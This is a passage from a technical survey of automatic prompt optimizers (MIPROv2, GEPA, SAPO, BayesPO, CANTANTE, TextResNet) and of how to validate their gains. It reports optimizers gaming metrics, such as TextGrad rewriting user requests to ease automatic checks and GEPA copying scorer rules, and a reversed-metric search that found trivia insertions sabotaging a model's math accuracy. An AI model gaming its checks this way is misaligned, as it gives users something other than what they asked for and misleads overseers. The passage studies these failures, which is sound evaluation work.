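### Choosing instructions and examples together

All these methods search mainly for instructions, but a prompt can also contain solved examples, and a pipeline has several prompts. DSPy, a programming framework, lets a developer describe each step of a pipeline as a module with named inputs and outputs. For example, a module might take a question and a summary and return a search query. An optimizer then finds the wording for each module's prompt.

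MIPROv2, a widely used DSPy optimizer, needs the pipeline, training examples and a metric. It first runs the pipeline on training inputs and saves the runs that succeed. Each module's inputs and outputs from those runs become solved examples for its prompt. A language model then writes candidate instructions for each module. Finally, MIPROv2 has to choose an instruction and a set of examples for every module at once.

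Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, ran MIPROv2 with 18 candidate instructions and 18 sets of examples. If every module has that many, there are 324 possible prompts for one module and $324^4$, about 11 billion, combinations for a pipeline of four. MIPROv2 deals with this by using a surrogate model, a cheap statistical model that predicts which untried combinations will do well. Its surrogate, a Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator, divides the combinations tried so far into a high-scoring group and the rest. It estimates how common each choice is in the two groups, and favours combinations $c$ for which this ratio is high:

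$$\frac{\ell(c)}{g(c)}$$

Here $\ell(c)$ is the estimated probability of $c$ among the high scorers, and $g(c)$ is the same estimate among the others. The program updates both estimates after each trial and finally returns a combination that did well in validation.

On HoVer, a fact-checking benchmark, MIPROv2 used 6,926 rollouts, enough to run about 23 combinations on all 300 validation examples. The surrogate therefore has to generalise from very few trials, which it can do only if an instruction that works well in some combinations tends to work well in others.

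Saving a pipeline's own runs as examples can also reduce accuracy if the pipeline is weak. In *CANTANTE*, Zehle (2026) added examples from early runs to the prompts of a mathematics pipeline, using a different optimizer. Accuracy fell by 9.2 points, which Zehle attributes to the examples steering later prompts towards the same faulty reasoning.

### GEPA

GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) appeared in July 2025. Agrawal and colleagues built it on two ideas. First, scoring often throws away useful text. When a program fails to compile, for example, the metric records a zero, while the compiler's error message may identify the faulty line. Second, a search that always revises its best prompt tends to get stuck on small variations of it.

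GEPA divides the training data into a validation set and a feedback set, from which it learns. It starts with a pool containing only the original pipeline, which it scores on every validation example. Each iteration then has six steps:

1. Sample a parent from the pool.
2. Choose one of the parent's modules, taking the modules in turn.
3. Run the parent on a small batch from the feedback set. Agrawal and colleagues used three examples. Record the traces, meaning the text that went into and came out of the module, including any reasoning.
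4. Give a language model the module's current prompt, the traces, the scores and any written feedback, and have it write a new prompt. This step is called reflection.
5. Run the revised pipeline on the same three examples, and discard it unless its score is higher than the parent's.
6. If it is higher, run the revised pipeline on the whole validation set and add it to the pool.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average score on the validation set. The metaprompt in step 4 instructs the model to include niche facts about the task from the feedback in the new prompt, because the model may not have them later, and to include any general strategy that worked.

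In step 1, GEPA picks the parent from the Pareto front. To build the front, it finds the best score on each validation example, keeps the prompts that achieve at least one of these scores, and removes any that another prompt dominates. One prompt dominates another if it scores at least as well on every example and better on at least one. GEPA then picks a parent at random from the remaining prompts, with probability proportional to the number of examples on which that prompt is best.

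In an invented example of one iteration, the task is to fill in a ten-field order form from a customer's email, and the score is the share of fields filled in correctly. The example uses a pool of three prompts and four validation emails.

| Prompt | Email 1 | Email 2 | Email 3 | Email 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | **0.8** | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| B | **0.9** | **0.8** | **0.7** | 0.4 | 0.70 |
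| C | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | **1.0** | 0.60 |

Prompt A ties for best on email 2, but B is at least as good on every email and better on three, so GEPA removes A. Of the remaining prompts, B is best on three emails and C on one, so GEPA picks B with probability 3/4 and C with probability 1/4. A search that always revised the best prompt would pick B every time.

Suppose the draw picks C. GEPA runs it on three emails from the feedback set, where it scores 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, an average of 0.5. The written feedback reports that the date field contained "next Tuesday" when the form needed a calendar date. The reflecting model adds a rule to work out such dates from the day the email was sent. The new prompt, D, scores 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7 on the same three emails, an average of 0.7, so it goes on to the validation set:

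| Prompt | Email 1 | Email 2 | Email 3 | Email 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.825 |

D now dominates C. The front consists of B, which is best on emails 1 and 2, and D, which is best on emails 3 and 4, so they are equally likely to be the next parent. If the search stopped here, GEPA would return D, which descends from a prompt that did not have the best average score.

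This iteration took ten rollouts and one call for reflection. With a realistic validation set of 300 examples, an accepted prompt takes 306 rollouts and a rejected one takes six. GEPA's budget for HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that require several documents, was 6,871 rollouts with Qwen3 8B, enough to accept about 21 new prompts. As Agrawal and colleagues note, most of the budget goes to validation, where the scores help to choose between prompts but not to write them.

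The resulting prompts are detailed. One HotpotQA module writes a second search query after reading a summary of the first results. Its starting prompt was only an instruction to produce a query from the question and the summary. GEPA's version for GPT-4.1 Mini explains that the missing documents often concern something mentioned in the summary but not in the question. For instance, if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the query should target the region.

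In Agrawal and colleagues' tests on six benchmarks, GPT-4.1 Mini averaged 53.0 without optimization, 58.7 with MIPROv2, 59.1 with TextGrad and 65.2 with GEPA. The GEPA runs cost \$86 in total and the MIPROv2 runs \$76. A separate test on Qwen3 8B supports sampling from the Pareto front. With the rest of the algorithm unchanged, Pareto sampling raised the average over four benchmarks by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the best prompt and 5.1 for a beam search.

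GEPA has an optional step called merge, which combines two candidates that descend from the same ancestor but have improved different modules. The new candidate takes the improved module from each. Merging raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by a further 1.1 points but lowered Qwen3 8B's by 2.5. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the drop to using the same settings for both models, and suggest merging only once the two lines of descent are different enough.

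The loop optimizes for whatever the metric rewards. When Agrawal and colleagues reversed the metric, GEPA searched for harmless-looking additions that made GPT-5 Mini fail. It found a prompt that mixed trivia about honey and dolphins into the instructions and cut accuracy on competition mathematics problems from 76% to 10%. Most answers ended with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of a number.

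### What changed in 2026

Several optimizers from 2026 change which edits a search may make and when it accepts them. In *From Monolithic to Modular*, Kulin, Zhuravlev and colleagues (2026) argue that rewriting a whole prompt can damage parts that were working. Their optimizer, SAPO, divides a prompt into four segments: role, context, tasks and output format. In each round it runs the prompt on 150 training examples, and a model compares the five best results with the five worst to decide which segments are weak. SAPO then writes five candidate prompts that mainly change those segments. The best candidate replaces the current prompt only if it scores higher on 100 validation examples. If candidates tie, SAPO chooses the one with the fewest changes.

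With this rule the validation score can never fall, but applying it takes about 650 rollouts per round. The rule also prevents the search from passing through a worse prompt to reach a better one, a limitation that Pareto sampling was meant to avoid. SAPO nevertheless beat GEPA on average over five datasets, by 0.819 to 0.777 on GPT-3.5-Turbo and by 0.828 to 0.772 on GPT-4o-mini. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and Agrawal and colleagues attribute GEPA's success partly to newer models being better at reflection, so the result is weak evidence about how the two methods compare on current models.

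Sharma and Henley also edit by segment, but in each round a model criticises all five sections of the prompt separately. Another step removes duplicate instructions that the edits introduce, so that the prompt doesn't keep growing. On a test of school science questions, this method raised Llama-3 8B's score from 75.0% to 79.1% and Mistral-7B's from 70.7% to 73.0%, while TextGrad changed each score by less than a point.

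Zhou and Ou's BayesPO replaces the search for a single best prompt with sampling from a probability distribution over prompts. Given a small set $\mathcal{D}$ of $K$ examples, the probability of a prompt $p$ is

$$\pi(p) = P(p \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto P(p) \prod_{i=1}^{K} P(y_i \mid p, x_i)$$

The first factor, $P(p)$, is how probable a language model finds the prompt as a piece of text, so it favours fluent prompts. The product is the probability of the correct answers given the prompt. BayesPO changes one token at a time, using gradients to propose replacements much as AutoPrompt did, and accepts a change from $p$ to $p'$ with probability

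$$\min\left\{1, \frac{\pi(p')\, q(p \mid p')}{\pi(p)\, q(p' \mid p)}\right\}$$

where $q(p' \mid p)$ is the probability of proposing $p'$ from $p$. The $q$ terms correct for the fact that some changes are proposed more often than their reverse. Unlike SAPO, BayesPO sometimes accepts a worse prompt, which gives it a way out of dead ends. It also runs several searches in parallel, some of which accept worse prompts more readily, and lets them exchange prompts. In a test with a missing line from a Chinese poem, a single search stayed stuck on the wrong line, but nine linked searches found the right one.

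Starting from APE's prompts, BayesPO raised the average accuracy on 24 small tasks from 60.0% to 63.2%. Accuracy rose on 13 tasks and fell on 9. The second-letter task, which went from 10% to 63%, accounts for more than two-thirds of the net gain. On a task that involves picking out members of a category, accuracy fell from 81% to 49%, even though the new prompt fitted the six examples in $\mathcal{D}$ much better than the old one. BayesPO also takes about ten times as long as APE and requires access to the model's weights, so Zhou and Ou present it as a way to refine prompts found by other methods.

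*Explore More, Validate Less* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) aims to reduce the computation used for validation. Its method first builds a pool of 100 prompts without using the validation set. The program tests each parent prompt on 15 training questions and draws five groups of three from these, each with at least one mistake. A model writes a revision for each group, and the revision enters the pool if it beats its parent on those three questions. The revisions can run in parallel because the groups don't depend on one another. Once the pool is full, the method runs 20 of its prompts on the validation set and returns the best.

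The method can choose those 20 almost at random, or it can train a small neural network to predict scores from the prompts' text and favour prompts that seem likely to score well and differ from those already tested. Over two models and five benchmarks, the network version beat the initial prompt in all ten comparisons, and the random version beat it in eight. Each version beat the other five times, so most of the benefit probably comes from the larger pool. GEPA, with 30 full validations, beat the initial prompt in only five of the ten, a much weaker result than in its original paper.

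### Which prompt caused the failure

When a pipeline fails, the metric scores only the whole run, but the fault may lie with just one of its prompts. Working out which one is the credit-assignment problem. In Zehle's example of a pipeline with a planner, a coder and an evaluator, the search shouldn't rewrite the planner's prompt if the coder introduces a bug. The source of the failure is often hard to identify. *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards* (2026) describes a data-analysis pipeline that fails to produce predictions. The first agent may not have saved a file, the second may have chosen an unsuitable algorithm, or the third may have made a mistake at the end.

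*DCFA* (2026) defines the decisive error as the step whose correction would produce the right outcome. If no single correction is enough, it is the step whose correction would help most. Applying this definition directly means correcting each step in turn and rerunning the pipeline, which takes a lot of compute. Programs that look for the decisive step in a record of the run find it in only about a third of failed runs, according to *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* (2026).

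MIPROv2 avoids having to decide which prompt caused a failure by scoring each combination of prompts as a unit. GEPA revises the modules in turn, regardless of which was at fault, and relies on the reflecting model to identify from the traces what the chosen module did wrong. TextGrad tries to find the source of a failure by having a model criticise the final output, then use that criticism to criticise the previous step, and so on back to the first.

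Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TextResNet*, describe three ways that passing criticism back through a pipeline can go wrong. In their example, a retriever finds documents and a generator answers from them. If the retriever finds the wrong document, the criticism may be too vague to be useful by the time it reaches the retriever. The generator may also be blamed for the error, and its revised prompt then pushes it to invent facts that the document lacks. In the third case, the generator reasons badly from the right document, but the criticism also reaches the retriever and changes a prompt that was working.

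TextResNet keeps each module's contribution separate from the module's input text, so a later critic can see both. A model divides the criticism into a part for the current module and a part for earlier ones. If the fault is entirely local, the earlier modules receive a signal that their output was fine. The optimizer also concentrates on the modules that have accumulated the most local criticism.

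On a five-module HotpotQA pipeline, TextResNet scored 46.2, DSPy with a MIPRO optimizer 44.9, and TextGrad 24.9, which is below the 33.9 of simple step-by-step prompting with no optimization. Huang and colleagues added the parts of TextResNet one by one and found that choosing which module to work on contributed 8.5 of the 21 points gained over TextGrad, while sending criticism to the right module contributed only about 1. TextGrad did improve results on a different HotpotQA pipeline in Agrawal and colleagues' tests, where it raised GPT-4.1 Mini from 38.0 to 62.3.

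When a system has only two prompts, an optimizer can measure one prompt's contribution by its effect on the other. Pan, Kan and colleagues did this for a system that judges AI-generated images. One prompt tells a model how to judge the images. The other tells a model how to describe them in words for the optimizer, which performs poorly when it reads many images at once. A description prompt's score is how much the judging prompt improves after the optimizer revises it using the descriptions. Testing each description prompt therefore requires a complete revision of the judging prompt, and the amount of computation would grow quickly with more prompts.

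Zehle's CANTANTE compares several versions of a pipeline on the same input. With nine candidate prompts for each of four agents there are 6,561 possible combinations, but CANTANTE runs only nine, using each candidate once. A language model reads the runs in small groups, along with their scores, and gives each agent in each run a credit between −1 and +1. The credit of candidate $i$ for agent $a$ is its average over the set of inputs $Q$:

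$$r_{a,i} = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} c_{q,a,i}$$

An ordinary prompt optimizer then works on each agent separately, with these credits in place of scores.

On school mathematics problems, CANTANTE reached 82.3%, compared with 69.8% for MIPROv2 and 61.3% for GEPA. On short programming tasks it reached 41.9%, compared with 23.0% for GEPA, and on HotpotQA it scored slightly below MIPROv2. To test how much the credits mattered, Zehle replaced each agent's credit with the whole pipeline's score. Accuracy on the mathematics problems fell by 13.4 points with the same number of search steps, but by only 4.4 points when the search spent the money saved on extra steps. Both figures come from a single run, and they suggest that much of CANTANTE's advantage comes from the optimizer it uses for each agent.

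The credits are also biased. The mathematics pipeline has three agents that do the same job and pass their answers to a fourth. The credits of the agent listed first had almost no relation to the pipeline's score, while those of the agent listed last had the strongest. Zehle suspects that the fourth agent gives more weight to what comes last in its prompt. If so, the credits correctly reflect each agent's influence on the result but don't reliably show which of the three prompts is best written.

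## Whether the prompt that wins the search is really better

A prompt search returns the candidate with the highest validation score, and that score is usually higher than the prompt would get on new examples. Every score is partly luck, since a prompt may happen to suit the examples in the validation set. Picking the top score favours lucky prompts as well as good ones, and the resulting overestimate is called selection error.

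### Twenty equally good prompts

Suppose a search compares 20 prompts that are all truly 70% accurate and scores each on 50 examples. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured accuracy and the true one, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{50}} \approx 0.065$$

or 6.5 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.87 standard errors above the mean. The winner's expected score is therefore about 82%, an apparent gain of 12 points from a search that gained nothing. With 1,000 examples the standard error falls to 1.4 points and the winner's expected score to 73%. The same calculation for other sizes gives these expected winning scores:

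| Prompts compared | 50 examples | 200 examples | 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 78% | 74% | 72% |
| 20 | 82% | 76% | 73% |
| 100 | 86% | 78% | 74% |

The calculation assumes that the prompts' scores are independent, as if each prompt were tested on its own set of examples. Real searches score every prompt on the same examples and often make one prompt by revising another, so the prompts tend to fail on the same inputs. If the scores of any two prompts have correlation $\rho$, the overestimate is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. With $\rho = 0.5$, the best of 20 prompts on 50 examples would score about 79% instead of 82%.

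A separate test set removes the error, because luck on the validation examples doesn't carry over to new ones. The winner's expected test score is 70%. But someone who scores five prompts on the test set and keeps the best is using it as a second validation set.

Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, estimated how much luck could have contributed to four real searches. They used GEPA and SkillOpt, an optimizer that edits a document of advice included in the prompt, with the model DeepSeek V4 Flash. Their rule of thumb for the gain that luck alone produces is

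$$\frac{\sigma_\Delta}{\sqrt{n}} \sqrt{2 \ln k}$$

where $n$ is the number of validation examples, $k$ is the number of candidates, and $\sigma_\Delta$ is the standard deviation, across examples, of the difference between a candidate's score and the original prompt's. The formula runs high for small searches. For 20 candidates, $\sqrt{2 \ln 20}$ is 2.45, whereas the exact figure is 1.87.

They therefore also ran a simulation. They took the winner's score differences on the individual examples, subtracted the average so that no real gain remained, and flipped the signs at random. They did this once for each candidate, kept the best average, and repeated the whole procedure 20,000 times. The table gives all gains in points.

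| Search | Validation examples | Candidates | Validation gain | Median gain from luck | Test gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 100 | 9 | 1.3 | 2.6 | −0.8 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 100 | 20 | 0.8 | 5.9 | −6.2 |
| SkillOpt, competition mathematics | 50 | 20 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.4 |
| GEPA, competition mathematics | 100 | 3 | 6.0 | 1.9 | 4.4 |

Two of the searches had a validation gain of 6 points, but only one gain persisted on the test set. That search had fewer candidates and more examples, and its validation gain was larger than 95% of the simulated gains.

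With another model, Qwen3.8-27B, SkillOpt raised the HotpotQA validation score from 62.0 to 77.6, yet the test score fell by 3.2 points. This reversal is hard to attribute to chance because the validation gain was so large. The unoptimized prompt scored 82.2 on the test set, about 20 points above the starting validation score, so the validation and test measurements probably differed in more than their examples.

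Early research on few-shot prompting had a related problem. A paper might report that a model had learned a task from five examples when the researchers had used hundreds more to choose the prompt's wording. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) tested prompt selection without the extra examples. For each of 41 kinds of fact, such as where a person was born, they had about 12 candidate prompts and five solved examples. They chose a prompt by cross-validation, which hides each example in turn and checks how well the model predicts it from the others.

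Across nine models of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 generations, the chosen prompts did only slightly better than prompts picked at random, and 5 to 7 points worse than the prompts that did best on held-out examples. For most model sizes, the chosen prompt had about a 56% chance of beating the average one. Perez and colleagues concluded that earlier work had overestimated how much models could do with a few examples. They argued that researchers should compare a prompt tuned on a large validation set with a model trained on the same total number of examples.

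### Comparing the winner with the original

The winning prompt's test score shows whether the search improved anything only when compared with the original prompt's score on the same test examples. The most informative examples are those where one prompt succeeds and the other fails.

On 250 competition mathematics problems, Giummarra and colleagues found that GEPA raised Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy from 82.8% to 90.4%. The original prompt and GEPA's both solved 204 of the problems and both failed on 21. GEPA's prompt alone solved 22, and the original alone solved 3. If the prompts were equally good, each of those 25 problems would be equally likely to be solved by either one, and a split at least as uneven as 22 to 3 would have a probability of about 0.0002 (McNemar's test). The 7.6-point difference has a standard error of 1.9 points when the results are paired by problem, compared with 3.0 if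 the two accuracies are treated as coming from separate sets of problems.

*A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* applied the same test to GPT-4o-mini on six datasets, with 200 test questions each. It compared zero-shot prompts, prompts with 100 to 300 solved examples, prompts with the five examples most similar to each question, and automatically optimized instructions. Retrieving similar examples had the highest average, 78.3%, but the best configuration was not significantly better than the runner-up on any dataset.

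That is weaker evidence of equality than it may seem. The runner-up was sometimes the same technique with a different number of examples, and the researchers did not test the largest gaps, such as retrieval's 66.0% against the zero-shot prompt's 54.5% on elementary mathematics. Selection error also affects the top scores. Each was the best of ten configurations on 200 questions, and if the ten were independent and equally good, the best would score about 5 points too high on average.

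Optimized instructions averaged between 74.0% and 74.3%, depending on the number of examples available, while the zero-shot prompts they started from averaged 74.5%. Of 18 optimized prompts, 6 beat their starting point on the test set, 11 did worse and 1 tied. The optimizer ran for only three rounds on an older model, but a developer who trusted its validation scores would have adopted many prompts that were no better than the ones it started with.

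### When a task gives the search a usable signal

A search can fail because its candidates hardly differ in quality, or because noise hides the differences. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, separate the two. Suppose there are $N$ candidate prompts and $K$ inputs, and the model answers each input $M$ times with each prompt. If a prompt leads to a correct answer on an input with probability $p$, a single right-or-wrong answer has variance $p(1-p)$. Let $v$ be the average of this quantity over all prompts and inputs, and let $s^2$ be the variance of the prompts' true accuracies on the $K$ inputs. The expected variance of the measured scores is then

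$$\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)\frac{v}{KM} + s^2$$

The part before the plus sign is noise from randomness in the model's answers, and it shrinks as the total number of answers, $KM$, grows. The part after it is the true difference between prompts, which is the signal the search depends on.

Testing on more inputs can shrink the difference between two prompts' average scores as well as the noise in those scores. Suppose prompt A leads to correct answers 80% of the time on one question and 20% on another, while prompt B does the reverse. Either question alone shows a clear difference between the prompts. Averaged over both questions, each prompt scores 50%, so sampling more answers to them won't tell the prompts apart.

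Gao and colleagues used 16 prompts and 128 answers per question to measure how much scores vary between prompts and between random answers to the same prompt. On IFBench, which tests whether a model obeys precise instructions about its output, the variation between prompts was larger. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the variation between random answers was larger. Their optimizer uses reinforcement learning to train a model that writes prompts, while the model that answers stays fixed. Training on 64 IFBench-style questions raised Qwen3-4B's IFBench score from 35.0% to 39.5%. Training on all 30 AIME questions from 2024 produced almost no improvement, and GEPA, another prompt optimizer, also produced almost none.

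Their remedy, p1, keeps only the few questions on which the candidate prompts differ most. A prompt trained on just two of the 2024 questions raised accuracy from 47.0% to 54.0% on the 2025 competition and from 54.4% to 62.2% on the 2026 one. The gain depended heavily on which questions were used. On the 2025 competition, a prompt trained on another highly ranked pair scored 50.1%, and two prompts trained on one question each scored 47.8% and 45.0%. With a smaller model, training on the best pair added only 1.4 points. On IFBench, where a prompt that helps on one question tends to help on the others, cutting the training set to four questions removed nearly all of the gain.

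Two questions are still not enough to judge a prompt. The formula treats the set of inputs as fixed, so it leaves out the effect of chance on which inputs are in the set. That effect causes the selection error in the 20-prompt example. A small set of revealing questions can help a search write better prompts, but checking the winner still requires a large, representative set.

### Which edits help which tasks

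Searches would also be more reliable if we knew in advance which changes to a prompt tend to help. Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, looked for patterns in about 20,000 records of prompt revisions made during optimization. Their main analysis used 2,095 revisions from DSPy's MIPROv2 on 11 benchmarks. For each revision, they recorded the change in accuracy and classified the text the optimizer had added, using GPT-4o ratings, simple counts and searches for particular phrases.

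An optimizer may add certain instructions mostly to prompts that are already struggling, which would make the instructions look harmful. Gong and Wen reduced this bias by weighting the revisions so that those with and without a given edit had similar starting points. They then corrected for the number of comparisons, because 75 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce about four false positives if nothing had any effect. Four associations survived:

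- Instructions such as "make sure to" or "do not" went with a loss of 10.3 points on arithmetic.
- Instructions to be brief or simple went with a loss of 8.3 points on logic puzzles.
- Redundant or irrelevant material went with a loss of 6.0 points on step-by-step tasks, such as joining the last letters of several words.
- Prompts to monitor one's own reasoning went with a gain of 6.2 points on those tasks.

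The arithmetic result comes mostly from one benchmark, where the unweighted loss was 27.7 points, compared with 1.9 on the other. Accuracy on arithmetic also started at 97%, so it could fall much further than it could rise. The result for redundant material conflicts with one of the study's checks, in which longer prompts were associated with a gain of 9.7 points on step-by-step tasks. The remaining 17,708 records, from TextGrad and GEPA, supported only broad tendencies, such as longer prompts doing slightly better on step-by-step tasks and slightly worse on questions that combine several facts.

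Optimizers also tend to change several things at once, and Gong and Wen describe their results as associations, not effects. The four patterns are reasonable suggestions for what to try removing from a prompt, but they can't replace testing the prompt.

### Requirements the metric leaves out

A prompt can score higher on fresh examples and still be worse to use, because the metric may cover only part of what the prompt is meant to do. Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, tested this with GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad. They preregistered their hypotheses, definitions and statistical tests before the main runs, though in their own code repository rather than a public registry.

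Claude Haiku 4.5 answered the questions and Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote the revised prompts. The three tasks were HotpotQA, SQuAD 2.0 (a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage), and IFEval (another test of following precise instructions). Each optimizer ran three times on each task, with at most 500 calls to Haiku per run.

For the two question-answering tasks, the original prompt required the output to be only a JSON object, a structured format that programs can read. Answers could be at most 20 words long and had to be "UNANSWERABLE" if the text didn't contain the answer. For HotpotQA, the output also had to include the titles of the supporting paragraphs. The optimizers received only the exact-match score, the share of answers identical to the reference. Han and Kim then counted the test items on which the output met a requirement with the original prompt but broke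 it with the optimized one, subtracted the items on which the reverse happened, and divided by the total.

On HotpotQA, the three optimizers raised exact match from 0.193 to between 0.406 and 0.536, but they also raised the net rate of citation failures by 10.7 to 41.6 points. Running the original prompt twice produced new failures on at most 0.7% of items, so random variation could not explain the increase. By the preregistered criterion, all three optimizers had broken requirements that the metric did not measure. The damage was largely confined to HotpotQA. On SQuAD 2.0, exact match rose from 0.350 to between 0.720 and 0.780, and the model became slightly better at recognising unanswerable questions. On IFEval, where the original prompt already scored 0.908, almost nothing changed.

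Han and Kim then noticed that failures of citation, answer length and abstention rose and fell together across the HotpotQA runs, which suggested a common cause. Their rules counted an output without a readable JSON object as breaking all three requirements. Of the 1,110 new citation failures, 1,092 were outputs of this kind. Every unreadable output in the two question-answering tasks was exactly 200 tokens long, the limit they had set. The optimized prompts had led Haiku to write out its reasoning before the JSON object, and the limit often cut off the response before the answer.

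To check this explanation, they ran the same HotpotQA prompts again with a limit of 1,024 tokens:

| HotpotQA | Token limit | Original | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 200 | 0.193 | 0.536 | 0.406 | 0.517 |
| | 1,024 | 0.193 | 0.622 | 0.639 | 0.549 |
| Outputs with no readable answer | 200 | 0.7% | 27.5% | 47.0% | 13.9% |
| | 1,024 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Net change in citation failures (points) | 200 | – | +22.3 | +41.6 | +10.7 |
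| | 1,024 | – | −3.6 | −3.3 | −2.2 |

With the higher token limit, citation failures no longer rose and exact match improved further. MIPROv2 also went from the weakest of the three optimizers to the strongest.

With the higher limit, outputs still broke the instruction to output only JSON. Reasoning came before the object in 26% to 62% of the optimized prompts' outputs, compared with 2.7% of the original's. The original prompt's outputs had broken the instruction differently, by wrapping the object in formatting marks that a program can easily strip. The optimizers had not deleted the instruction. In 61 of 63 cases, the key phrase of a requirement was still in the optimized prompt.

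The later analysis found that the optimized prompts made the model reason aloud despite an instruction not to. This replaces the broader conclusion suggested by the preregistered result alone, that optimizing for accuracy makes a model careless about citations and about admitting that it doesn't know. Analyses designed after seeing the data deserve some suspicion, but this one led to a clear prediction that could have failed in the second run. That run reused the prompts found under the 200-token limit instead of repeating the search. The original result still holds for any system with such a limit, where up to 47% of responses would have given users no answer while the accuracy score more than doubled.

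### Prompts that exploit the metric

Optimizers can also raise a score by exploiting how it is calculated. Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026), in *PrefPO*, call this prompt hacking. They worked with 148 requests from IFEval on which GPT-4o had failed at least once in 20 attempts. TextGrad changed one request from at least 50 sentences to exactly 65. Other prompts cut a 300-word limit to 200 or banned words the original request allowed. Such changes make the automatic check easier to pass, but the user gets something different from what they asked for.

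A GPT-4.1 judge flagged 86% of TextGrad's prompts for hacking and 37% of those from PrefPO, the researchers' own optimizer. In PrefPO, a model compares the outputs of two prompts, and another call rewrites the prompt whose output was worse. The judge also flagged 12.8% of the original, unoptimized requests, and nobody compared its verdicts with human ones. The percentages are therefore rough, but the judge's errors alone are unlikely to explain the gap between 86% and 12.8%. The hacking did not show up in the metric, since TextGrad's prompts passed all 20 attempts on 84.5% of requests and PrefPO's on 82.4%.

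TextGrad's prompts were also on average 14.7 times as long as the originals. One original prompt asked for a poem about two people in a coffee shop that had to end with a specific sentence. TextGrad's version had 4,002 characters of instructions, including one to check the numerical code of the last character. PrefPO's version had 350 characters and passed just as often.

Sometimes only part of a gain comes from exploiting the scorer. *Compile as Hypothesis* (Yang and Li, 2026) found no significant gain from most of its searches, but on a financial analysis task GEPA raised GPT-6's score from 0.704 to 0.844. The new prompt included a section of style rules that GEPA had reconstructed from the scorer's feedback, and deleting it lowered the score to 0.809. By this measure, about 3.5 of the 14 points came from copying the scoring rules and 10.5 from better instructions for the task. The split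 is approximate because it rests on one prompt and a small test set, and the paper also reports a score of 0.891 for the same search.

### How to accept an optimized prompt

These results justify the following procedure:

1. Before the search, set aside a test set and write down every requirement the prompt must meet, including those the metric leaves out. Use the output limit and the parsing code of the finished system.
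2. Choose a single winner on the validation set, without looking at the test set.
3. Run the winner and the original prompt on every test example, close together in time in case the supplier changes the model. Count the examples that only one of them gets right and apply McNemar's test. If the prompts disagree on 10% of examples, an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 5 points takes about 300 examples, and a gain of 2 points takes about 2,000.
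4. Check the other requirements, and count truncated and unreadable outputs separately. Run the original prompt twice to see how much these counts vary by chance. Han and Kim tried a rule that rejected any prompt with a net increase in violations, and in three runs it rejected the original prompt itself.
5. Read the winning prompt. If it contains rules that seem to come from the scorer, delete them and measure the score again.
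6. Adopt the new prompt if the gain is clear of chance and worth any extra length or delay. Otherwise keep the original.

Caution can also lead to the wrong choice, because the original prompt is sometimes worse. Yang and Li compared an elaborate acceptance rule with simply taking the highest validation score in 77 decisions. The simple rule won 47 times and the elaborate one 37, with some ties, mostly because the elaborate rule returned to the original prompt unnecessarily. If a bad choice is easy to reverse, the highest validation score may be a good enough guide to which prompt to use, though not to how well it will perform.

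## What no prompt can make a model do

In 2020, people who saw GPT-3 fail at a task often concluded that the model could not do it. Gwern Branwen replied that one failed prompt shows very little, because what matters is whether any prompt works. In the notation of the search objective, a model $M$ can do a task to a required standard $c$ if

$$\exists\, p \in \mathcal{P}: \quad \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\,s(M(p(x)),\, y)\,\big] \ge c$$

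A single prompt that reaches $c$ proves this statement. Disproving it would require showing that every prompt in $\mathcal{P}$ fails, and nobody can run them all. Failure with one prompt can easily mislead. In Zhou and Ou's second-letter task, a model that mostly failed with APE's instruction mostly succeeded with BayesPO's revision of it.

Even when a prompt succeeds, the result needs checking, because the model may still be unable to do the task. Random guessing gets about a quarter of the answers right on a four-option test. If the prompt contains the solution, the result reflects the prompt author's knowledge rather than the model's ability.

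Failures limit how common working prompts are likely to be. Suppose a search draws $n$ prompts independently at random from some source, and a share $q$ of the prompts in that source would work. The probability that all $n$ fail is $(1-q)^n$. If 100 prompts all fail, $q$ is below about 3% with 95% confidence, and for $n$ failures the limit is roughly $3/n$. This limit applies only to prompts from the same source. A hundred failures by a program that rewords one instruction are weak evidence about what an expert might write.

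### What a failed evaluation shows

AI companies and government institutes test whether models can help with dangerous work, such as breaking into computer systems. The results influence which safeguards a model needs before release. A model's failure is the reassuring result, but it may only mean that the evaluator didn't find the right prompt. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 would get the dangerous help. An evaluator who tries 100 prompts has a 90% chance of missing it, while someone who later tries 10,000 from the same source will almost certainly find one. Users can also share a working prompt, so only one of them has to find it.

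A report that a model failed is therefore incomplete without the number of prompts the evaluator tried, who or what wrote them, how many attempts each prompt got, and what tools and output length the model had. Any of these can make a model seem unable to do a task it can do, as the 200-token limit did in Han and Kim's experiments.

Studies of prompt optimizers from 2025 and 2026 are a partial model for this kind of reporting, because they usually state how many rollouts each search used. But these counts leave out some of the work. Yang and Li, following GEPA's accounting, count the runs that test prompts but not the calls in which a model writes new ones. Two searches with the same number of rollouts can therefore put very different amounts of work into each prompt.

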